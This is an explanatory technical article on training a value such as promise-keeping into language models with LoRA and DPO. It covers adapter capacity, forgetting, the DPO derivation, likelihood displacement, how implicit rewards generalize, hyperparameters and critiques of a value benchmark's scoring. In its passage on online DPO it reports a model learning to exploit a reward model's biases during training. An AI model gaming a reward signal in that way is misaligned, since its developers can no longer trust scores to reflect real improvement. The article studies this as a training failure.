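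Thinking Machines varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and tuned the learning rate for every condition. On small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA with a high enough rank learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. At low ranks, learning slowed after a number of steps that depended on the rank. The company interprets this slowdown as the adapter running out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

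The company has a commercial interest in this result, since it announced a LoRA training service in the same week, as timkellogg.me's *ThinkyMachines* (2025) notes. However, other researchers can check the work by following the reproduction instructions in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide named after the post.

A rough calculation suggests that capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle when training a LoRA adapter on preference data. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per weight, and estimates that memorizing a typical dataset takes about one bit per token. Ten thousand pairs like the rewritten concert pair would contain around 800,000 tokens of answers, which would take around 800,000 bits to memorize. The 12.6-million-weight adapter could hold about 25 million bits, and learning to prefer promise-keeping should take much less capacity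 than memorizing every word.

This calculation is only a guide. It also implies that the rank-64 adapter of Biderman and colleagues had ample capacity for their programming data, yet it scored well below full fine-tuning. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement. Thinking Machines' supervised experiments mostly compared how well models predicted text, while Biderman and colleagues counted solved problems.

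In an early comparison of LoRA ranks for DPO, Qi, Li and colleagues (2024, *Online DPO*) trained small models at ranks 16 and 256 and had GPT-4 compare the models' outputs with examples from the datasets. From rank 16 to rank 256, plain DPO's average win rate over five trials rose from 48.8% to 49.4% for writing with a given sentiment, from 19.4% to 21.1% for summaries and from 19.2% to 20.3% for dialogue. Sixteen times as many adapter weights raised the win rate by less than two percentage points on each task, and each difference is smaller than the reported variation at rank 256. The experiment didn't include full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether both ranks fell short of it.

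### Does LoRA forget less?

Forgetting means losing abilities that the model had before training. For example, a model might learn to value promises but get worse at answering science questions.

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. After instruction training on programming, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% and the rank-64 LoRA model 50.9%. But the rank-64 model had also learned less programming, so rank 256 is the fairer comparison. It matched full fine-tuning on programming and still forgot less. After 16 passes through the mathematics data, the advantage nearly disappeared, with rank 256 scoring 56.7% and full fine-tuning 55.9%. LoRA also doesn't prevent forgetting altogether. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial loss with ordinary LoRA, and that penalizing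 movement away from the original model recovered roughly 4 percentage points.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared how the two methods change a model's weight matrices. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. The strongest directions after full fine-tuning closely resembled those of the original matrix, but some of the strongest after LoRA were unlike any original direction. The researchers call these intruder dimensions, defined as directions whose cosine similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold.

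Models with more intruder dimensions forgot more, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in RoBERTa, a small language model, and 0.59 in LLaMA2-7B. The researchers tested whether these dimensions cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing them to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength instead increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions contribute to forgetting and that the model hardly needs them at full strength for the task it was trained on.

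In these experiments, $\alpha = 8$ and $\alpha = 2r$ gave equivalent task accuracy, but $\alpha = 8$ caused more forgetting. At high learning rates, LoRA also caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. A developer who chooses settings only by their score on held-out promise pairs could therefore increase forgetting without noticing.

Training on several tasks in turn also removed LoRA's advantage. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging the adapter into the model after each task and starting a new one. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, as intruder dimensions accumulated. Teaching promise-keeping, then honesty, then fairness in this way carries the same risk. Keeping a separate adapter for each value avoids the accumulation.

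### Does LoRA generalize less?

Scores for learning and remembering don't measure whether a value carries over to new domains. LoRA would have a larger generalization gap than full fine-tuning if both gave the same gain in-domain, say on promises to friends, but LoRA gave a smaller gain on promises to customers or on the same questions in another language.

Shuttleworth and colleagues use "out-of-distribution generalization" to mean that a model retains its ability on text and tasks like those it saw before fine-tuning. This is the opposite of forgetting, and it can conflict with spreading a trained value to new contexts. After training on promises in English, for example, a model should keep its mathematical ability but change its advice about promises in Spanish. A method that keeps a model close to its starting point could leave both unchanged, so evidence that LoRA forgets less does not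 show that it generalizes well.

There are plausible arguments both for and against LoRA's gains carrying out of domain. In one layer of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA strongly amplified directions that were present but not prominent in the original matrix. If a model already represents promises in a similar way across topics and languages, amplifying a few such directions might change its behaviour widely. Researchers have produced broad changes in behaviour with rank-1 adapters. However, LoRA can also add directions unlike the original ones, called intruder dimensions, and a new direction that fits only the training examples could raise the in-domain score but do little elsewhere.

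Bhandari and colleagues found that training on one objective could harm or improve another, depending on the training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA and DPO and measured the share of pairs on which training had increased the model's relative preference for the better answer, with 50% meaning no overall change. After training on harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, the share was 67.0% on held-out harmlessness pairs but 38.1% on helpfulness pairs, so training had pushed the model away from the more helpful answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training gave 95.6% on harmlessness and 51.4% on helpfulness, while helpfulness training gave 73.5% on harmlessness. These results only measure how the model ranks answers, and without a full fine-tuning condition they can't show what LoRA contributed.

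None of the studies described here isolates LoRA's effect on how far a value carries out of domain. Comparing the value experiments doesn't isolate it either. Bhatia and colleagues updated all the weights and Nie and colleagues used LoRA, but their data, training objectives and tests also differed.

In a direct test, researchers would train the same model on the same promise pairs with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at several ranks, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They would then take versions that score equally on held-out promises to friends and compare them on promises to customers, questions in other languages and choices in games. They would also need to repeat each run to separate real differences from chance variation. A developer who can't afford full fine-tuning can still do the LoRA part of this test by training at ranks 16 and 256 and comparing the generalization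 gaps.

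## Training on preferred and rejected answers with DPO

DPO updates the adapter's weights by reducing a loss, a number that compares how far the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers have moved from their starting values. The loss can therefore fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. It also doesn't measure the model's behavior outside the training pairs.

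### From preferences to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the objective that RLHF already used. They keep RLHF's usual assumption about how rewards determine preferences, which is called the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If the answer that keeps the promise has a reward of 2 and the one that breaks it has a reward of 1, people should prefer the promise-keeping answer 73% of the time. This percentage depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

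For one prompt, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the reward minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

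$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$, so the best policy is the one that minimizes the KL divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to the concert question. One keeps the promise and has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1, and the other breaks it and has a probability of 0.8 and a reward of 0. The probability of keeping the promise rises to 0.40 with $\beta = 1$, to 0.65 with $\beta = 0.5$, and to more than 0.999 with $\beta = 0.1$.

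A real language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute $Z(x)$. DPO gets around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so they share the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. Rafailov and colleagues then replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. This gives each answer an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the change in its log-likelihood since the start of training:

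$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training looks for the weights that make the observed preferences most probable, so the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

DPO needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, its implicit reward can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This term affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

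DPO's practical benefit is a simpler training program. Xiao and colleagues count four models in memory for classic RLHF and two for DPO. With LoRA, a single set of base weights can serve as both DPO models.

### The gradient

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the model:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

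Training moves against this gradient, so the last bracket raises the log-likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight of each pair is $\beta\,\sigma(\cdot)$. At the start, the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of $\beta/2$. The weight approaches $\beta$ for pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly and zero for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

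### A worked example

Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose that training changes the concert pair as follows.

| | Answer that keeps the promise (preferred) | Answer that breaks it (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood before training | −40 | −42 |
| Log-likelihood after training | −44 | −60 |
| Change | −4 | −18 |
| Implicit reward after training | −0.4 | −1.8 |

Training improves the loss and both margins. The margin in implicit rewards grows from 0 to 1.4. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and $\sigma(1.4) \approx 0.80$, the loss drops from 0.693 to about 0.22. The margin in log-likelihoods grows from 2 to 16.

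But the preferred answer is now about 55 times less likely than before, because $e^4 \approx 55$. The loss improved only because the rejected answer fell further, becoming about 66 million times less likely. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer's log-probability had risen by 4 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 10.

### What beta controls

The worked example shows how a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference. For the loss to fall to 0.22, the gap between the two changes in log-likelihood has to reach 140 when $\beta = 0.01$, 14 when $\beta = 0.1$, and only 1.4 when $\beta = 1$.

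*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) calculates how far a single pair can move before its weight in the gradient becomes negligible. If $\tau$ is the weight at which movement practically stops, the largest gap is

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

With the paper's $\tau$ of 0.000637, this ceiling is about 29 at $\beta = 0.2$, and the average gap on validation pairs reached 14.9. The ceiling would be about 51 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 171 at $\beta = 0.02$.

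In most LoRA runs, a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) likewise describes a small $\beta$ as aggressive and a large one as conservative, while *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) warns that a large $\beta$ can cause overly aggressive updates. Both can be right about different stages of training. A large $\beta$ multiplies the gradient, so early steps may be bigger, but the weight of each pair then fades sooner and the model ends up closer to the reference. Adam rescales gradients by their recent size, which should cancel much of the early effect.

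### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect in the worked example "likelihood displacement". It occurs when training reduces both the loss and the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

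The exact wording of the preferred concert answer was always very improbable, so the drop in its probability does little harm in itself. The model may now use other words to recommend keeping the promise, or it may recommend something quite different. The numbers in the table don't show which.

DPO can make a preferred answer less likely even though the gradient pushes it up, because both pushes act on the same weights, and pushing the rejected answer down can also lower a similar preferred one. To score a possible next token, a model multiplies a vector for the context by a vector for the token. Suppose, for simplicity, that each token's vector is a single number, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of the difference between them, which is +1. A step of that size adds 1 to the score of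 "Yes", takes 1 from "No" and takes 2 from "Never". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "No" still falls and only "Yes" rises.

Razin and colleagues saw this happen in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were variants such as lowercase "yes", which is benign.

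They then tested a realistic case, in which a developer wants a chat model to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model labeled refusals as preferred over other answers. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a general reward model picked the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

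This makes pairs whose answers take the same stance a bigger concern than if they only taught style. If both answers recommend keeping the promise, training on the pair could make the model more likely to recommend breaking it.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden vectors, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

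$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the probability of the preferred answers always fell further for groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. So the rewritten concert pair, whose answers share a format but give opposite advice, is not necessarily risky. A developer can check by computing the score in one pass over the data.

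In the refusal experiment, training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after a correction for length, prevented the damage and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. This filtering discards at least 85% of the pairs, which is a reason to write pairs with a clear difference in value from the start.

### Remedies in the loss

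The most common remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, which penalizes any fall in the preferred answer's probability. Razin and colleagues found that this prevented the drop in the refusal rate but raised the rate less than filtering did. The term discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the preferred concert answer in the worked example has 40 tokens and the added term is its average negative log-likelihood per token, with a weight of 1. The term rises from 1.0 to 1.1 while the DPO loss falls by 0.47, so the total loss still falls.

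In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a version of DPO with such a term largely suppressed the decline of preferred answers. The study had no run without the term, so the term's contribution is unknown. The paper also describes Cal-DPO, which calibrates the implicit reward to keep the preferred answer's reward from declining.

Other researchers change the objective more deeply. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance and works out which ones resist displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue. It argues that pairs with similar answers may be unsuitable for a margin-based loss but can still provide useful information. Its method looks for small changes to the model that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected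 one less likely. With all of these methods, it is still necessary to read what the trained model writes.

### Why a low loss says little about new prompts

The DPO loss compares a preferred and a rejected answer to each training prompt. Suppose a prompt asks whether to go to a concert or keep a promise to help a friend move, and every training pair contrasts those two choices. The model could also suggest postponing the move, inventing an illness or asking the friend for advice. No pair contains these answers, so training changes their probabilities only through the weights they share with the answers in the pairs. The same is true of every answer to a prompt outside the training data, such as one about a promise to a lender.

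In DPO, the reference model protects against drift less than the derivation suggests. DPO compares the current model with the reference only on stored answers, whereas RLHF computes its KL penalty on answers the current model writes and can therefore detect drift into unfamiliar text.

Theory supports this concern. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much a lower loss raises the expected reward. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites a proof that DPO on fixed data needs global coverage before a low loss can guarantee good performance. Global coverage roughly means that the data represent every kind of answer the trained model might come to favour. RLHF with fresh samples needs coverage only near the reference model.

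Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026) found in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* that even the lowest validation loss, measured on held-out pairs, was only a weak guide to which settings did best on later benchmarks.

### How well the implicit reward generalizes

A DPO-trained model can rank answers by their implicit rewards, so researchers can compare it with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one of three preference datasets at a time (HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback) and measured how often each trained model ranked the preferred answer higher. They tested on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets, and repeated each run three times. The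 accuracies, averaged over the three training datasets, were as follows.

| Model | Implicit, in domain | Explicit, in domain | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

In domain, the explicit reward model won 52% of the comparisons with the implicit reward, close to a tie. On the other datasets it won more than 90%. Out of domain, accuracy fell by an average of about 13 points for the implicit reward and 10 for the explicit one, so using an explicit reward model would recover only about 3 of those 13 points.

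The implicit reward sometimes scored higher. On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena averaged 60.1% with the implicit reward and 56.3% with the explicit one. When it was trained on HH-RLHF, the explicit reward scored higher, at 68.5% to 61.6%. The datasets differed in prompts, answers and labellers at once, but the explicit model also did better in more controlled tests, both when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles and when a different model wrote the answers.

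Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden vector that summarizes the prompt and answer and tends to reflect their meaning. An implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of specific tokens, so it depends more on wording. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement, and then paraphrased the answers. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because they almost always preferred the answers that disagreed.

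Eight training answers is an extreme case, but explicit models trained on UltraFeedback were also more robust when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. However, the implicit models did as well or better when the topic changed to mathematics or code. This conflicts somewhat with Lin and colleagues' news-article result, though the two studies used different models and datasets. The implicit models' weakness on new wording is better established than any weakness on new topics.

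A developer can test for this problem with little extra work by paraphrasing both answers in the held-out promise pairs and ranking them again. Varying the wording across the training data also helps, so that keeping a promise isn't always phrased as "I'd help your friend move."

A model can rank answers well without being able to write good ones. Razin and colleagues trained models to recognize a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but the models never wrote a correct route. They prove that a DPO-trained model can rank perfectly while its probability of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor, so a probability that starts near zero can stay near zero.

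### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Xiao and colleagues rate DPO as weak and RLHF as strong at generalizing beyond the training data. Results for written answers are less one-sided. Rafailov and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO 58% of the time.

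They then gave both models news articles without further training. DPO's win rate against the human summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%. The drop from Reddit to news is hard to interpret because the human summaries also changed, but DPO kept its lead. The models were small by current standards, and the paper calls the evidence initial. The experiment shows that an imperfect implicit reward doesn't always produce a worse writer. But summarizing is a skill rather than a value, so the experiment can't show whether promise-keeping would survive the same change.

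### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Standard DPO is offline, so the pairs stay fixed during training. In online DPO, the current model generates new answers as it learns, and a judge turns them into new pairs. Iterative DPO is an intermediate version that does this in rounds. New pairs address the coverage problem directly because they include the kinds of answers the model has become more likely to produce.

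The benefit of further rounds of DPO depends heavily on which reward model ranks the answers. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds on Gemma-2B, in which the model wrote eight answers to each prompt and a reward model chose the best and the worst. The win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, was 10.1% after ordinary DPO. The extra rounds raised it to 13.9% with an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with DPO's implicit reward.

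*CroCo*, by contrast, found that offline DPO worked better than online DPO for EuroLLM-9B on Danish tasks. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain, while online DPO, using the same external reward model, stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The paper attributes this to the online model learning to exploit the reward model's biases during training. In offline DPO, the reward model labels a fixed set of pairs once, so the policy can't learn to exploit its errors by trying new answers.

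For promise-keeping, using a reward model trained on general chat is risky, because it may score answers on warmth or length regardless of how they treat the promise. Freshly generated pairs also tend to contain two answers with the same stance, which is the kind of pair that caused the collapse in refusals. A cautious developer would start with fixed pairs that clearly differ in the value. If new answers show a weakness, such as a habit of suggesting excuses, the developer can add a round of pairs about it after checking a sample by hand. Training time is another reason to work in rounds, since Xiao and colleagues report that generating answers takes about 70% of the time in online training.

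### Choosing the settings

Three studies tuned $\beta$, and each chose a different value. Lin and colleagues chose 0.03 for general preference data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on legal questions, found 0.1 best. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* chose 0.2 for recognizing paraphrases, although the differences were modest. Mahadik and Golebiowski found that good settings don't transfer from one dataset to another and that the best learning rate varies with model size.

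The legal study is the closest match to training on a small value dataset, since it used LoRA and only 2,540 pairs. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 made the model lose its ability to follow instructions. A learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ caused gradient spikes on pairs about refusals, and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ was too slow to reach a good result in three epochs, or passes through the data. Three epochs worked best, and a fourth lowered held-out accuracy by 0.5 points. These comparisons used one random seed, so small differences may be due to chance. A reasonable first run for the promise data would use $\beta = 0.1$, a learning rate between those two values and at most three epochs. Trying $\beta$ values of 0.03 and 0.3 would then show whether the result depends on $\beta$. Mahadik and Golebiowski found that short trial runs can make this search take much less compute.

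Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DPO matters because DPO works best when the reference model could plausibly have written the answers. If no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues first train on the preferred answers alone and use the resulting model as the reference. A developer who starts from a chat model can often skip this step, unless that model almost never gives the preferred kind of answer, such as a recommendation to keep a promise.

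The developer has to choose when to stop training because the loss never reaches zero. *Margin Adaptive DPO* points out that when every annotator prefers the same answer, only an infinite reward margin between the two answers fits the data perfectly. This is always the case for a value dataset with one intended label per pair, so DPO keeps widening the margin for as long as training continues. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), an alternative loss, gives the margin a finite target. With ordinary DPO, the developer can save the adapter several times per epoch and choose a version by comparing the saved versions' answers to a separate set of promise questions.

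### Curves that warn of trouble

A plot of the loss alone would not have shown the problem in the worked example, so the developer should also plot the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers separately, on both training and held-out pairs. If a preferred answer's implicit reward is below zero, the answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) documents three harmful patterns in Pythia-410M, a small model trained on HH-RLHF. In absolute drift, the preferred and rejected answers both lose probability while the margin between them improves. In squeezing, probability shifts from both answers to outputs the model already favoured. In valley collapse, answers that were already improbable lose a disproportionate amount of probability. The table adds two signs of more ordinary problems.

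| Pattern | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Both log-likelihoods fall while the margin grows | Displacement, which may be benign | Read new answers, then remove similar pairs or add an SFT term |
| New answers to the same prompt become nearly identical | Squeezing | Return to an earlier version and lower the learning rate |
| The rejected answer keeps plunging after the model ranks it correctly | Valley collapse | Stop earlier or raise $\beta$ |
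| The training margin grows but held-out ranking accuracy falls | Overfitting | Use fewer epochs or more varied pairs |
| The gradient shows sudden spikes | Learning rate too high | Lower it and inspect the pairs in those batches |

Many models improve under DPO even though the log-likelihood of the preferred answers falls, so a fall alone is not enough reason to abandon a run. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites theoretical work that predicts such a fall. To find out where the probability went, the developer can have each saved version answer 50 held-out promise questions ten times each and count how many answers recommend keeping the promise, breaking it or neither. If more answers recommend keeping the promise as the log-likelihood falls, the shift in probability is probably harmless. If fewer do, the model is losing the value that the pairs were meant to teach.

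## Measuring the gain on familiar data and on a second benchmark

After training, a developer needs to know how much the model improved on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, and how much of that improvement carries over to other data. Liang, Zhao and colleagues measured both in *MVPBench* (September 2025) for models trained with LoRA and DPO. They later revised the paper and renamed the benchmark DiverValue-Bench. In the revised results, the models gain more than 50 points on familiar data and about two on a second benchmark. Both gains are hard to interpret because the score mixes how often a model ranks pairs correctly with how wide its margins are.

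### From survey ratings to preference pairs

The preference data come from PRISM, whose participants rated from 0 to 100 how important various qualities are in an AI model's answers before talking to any model. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn these ratings into labels, counting 80 or more as a high preference and 60 or less as a low one. This produced 8,007 records, about one for each PRISM conversation.

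GPT-4o then wrote three questions for each record, drawing on the person's preferences, earlier conversations and self-description. For each question, it wrote one answer that fitted the preferences and one that went against them. The researchers attached a profile with the person's age, gender, education, employment, English proficiency, country of birth and marital status. The first version had 24,020 items and the revised one has 23,763. A blind human audit of the revised data found 96.76% agreement, so readers can usually see the contrast between the two answers.

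A participant who completed all six PRISM conversations contributes about 18 items, which share one set of survey ratings. With a random split by item, most people in the test set would also have appeared in the training set. The revised paper uses a user-disjoint split, which puts all of a person's items in either the training set or the test set. The test therefore measures performance on new people, but it is still in domain because GPT-4o wrote the training and test items in the same way.

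### What the pairs reward

The benchmark's seven "values" are qualities of answers, such as creativity and factuality. The PRISM survey also asked whether it matters that a model reflects the participant's own values, but the benchmark leaves this item out. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that participants disagreed widely on it, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness had means between 86 and 89, so most participants receive the same "high" label for all three.

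This probably makes many of the pairs easy. When someone wants factual answers, a response that deliberately goes against that preference is likely to contain errors, and almost any reader would reject it. A model can learn to avoid such responses without learning anything about how people differ.

The profiles may not help much either, because age, education and country of birth are weak guides to whether someone wants creative answers, and the model's input doesn't include the ratings behind the label. A model that ranks nearly all the test pairs correctly has therefore probably learned what the preferred answers have in common across people. A developer can check this by shuffling the profiles among the test items. If the score hardly changes, the model isn't using the profiles.

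The benchmark records what people said they wanted in general, which may not match what they choose in practice. After each conversation, PRISM asked participants how well their favourite model had done on the same qualities and why they had chosen it. These later ratings correlated only weakly with the survey. The PRISM researchers suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may explain the difference.

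### The training and the revised results

In the first version, the researchers trained four Llama 2 models, the 7- and 13-billion-weight sizes in both base and chat form. They applied LoRA to the query and value matrices at rank 16 with $\alpha = 32$, which meant training 8.4 million weights in the smaller models. They randomly switched off 5% of the adapter's inputs to reduce overfitting. For DPO, they set $\beta = 0.1$ and trained for three epochs at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Each graphics card processed two examples at a time and combined the gradients from four batches before updating the weights.

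The revised paper repeats its runs with three random seeds. Its scores, which cover several models, fall in these ranges:

| Test data | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverValue-Bench, new users | About 27% | 78–89% | About 51–62 points |
| UF-P-4, the second benchmark | About 17–21% | 19–22% | 1.2–2.3 points |

Each model's gain on UF-P-4 is about 2% to 4% of its in-domain gain. For example, if a model gained 60 points on new users and 1.8 on UF-P-4, the share would be 3%. Neither the score nor the second benchmark supports a claim as precise as "97% of the training effect failed to carry over."

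### What the revised score counts

The score is called Optimized Preference Alignment (OPA). For each test pair, take the margin $m$, the log-likelihood of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The evaluator compares the margin with six thresholds $\tau_k$, finds the share of pairs that exceed each threshold, and averages the six shares:

$$\text{OPA} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[m_i > \tau_k\right]\right)$$

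Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The margin cannot be a difference in implicit rewards, because those are zero for every answer before training. All untuned models would then have the same score on both benchmarks, but the reported starting scores differ.

An ordinary ranking test has one threshold, at zero. OPA has six, two no higher than 0.2 and four no lower than 2, so a high score also requires wide margins. A model that ranks every pair correctly, with margins between 0.2 and 2, passes only two of the six thresholds and scores 33%.

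This makes the starting score of 27% ambiguous. Suppose an untuned model ranks 80% of the pairs correctly, always with a margin between 0.2 and 2. Its OPA is

$$0.80 \times \frac{2}{6} \approx 27\%$$

Suppose training pushes those margins above the highest threshold and leaves the other 20% of the pairs wrong. OPA rises to 80%, although the model ranks no more pairs correctly than before.

These numbers are invented, but the formula allows a wide range of cases. With an OPA of 27%, anywhere from 27% to 100% of pairs could pass the lowest threshold. The share is 27% if every pair that passes one threshold passes them all, and higher if many pairs pass only the first or second. With an OPA of 78%, the share is between 78% and 100%. The rise in OPA could therefore reflect a large improvement in ranking or almost none.

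Much of the rise may come from wider margins, because DPO keeps widening the margin after the model already ranks a pair correctly. This is an inference, not a finding of the paper. A developer who reads "from 27% to 80%" will probably think instead that the model used to choose wrongly and now chooses correctly. To check this, the evaluator needs the share of pairs with a margin above zero, before and after training.

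### An earlier measure with the same name

The first version also reported a score called OPA, but calculated it differently. It counted a pair as a success if

$$\Delta_{\text{policy}} > \Delta_{\text{ref}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's log-likelihood minus the rejected answer's, under the trained model and the reference model respectively. The results were as follows, with SPMR, a measure of the model's written answers, in the third column. The last column divides the gain on UF-P-4 by the gain in OPA on the first version's own test set.

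| Model | OPA in domain | SPMR in domain | OPA on UF-P-4 | UF-P-4 gain as share of in-domain gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.08% → 99.60% | 5.87% → 26.60% | 50.47% → 54.90% | 8.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.91% → 99.62% | 5.95% → 31.12% | 51.58% → 56.01% | 8.6% |
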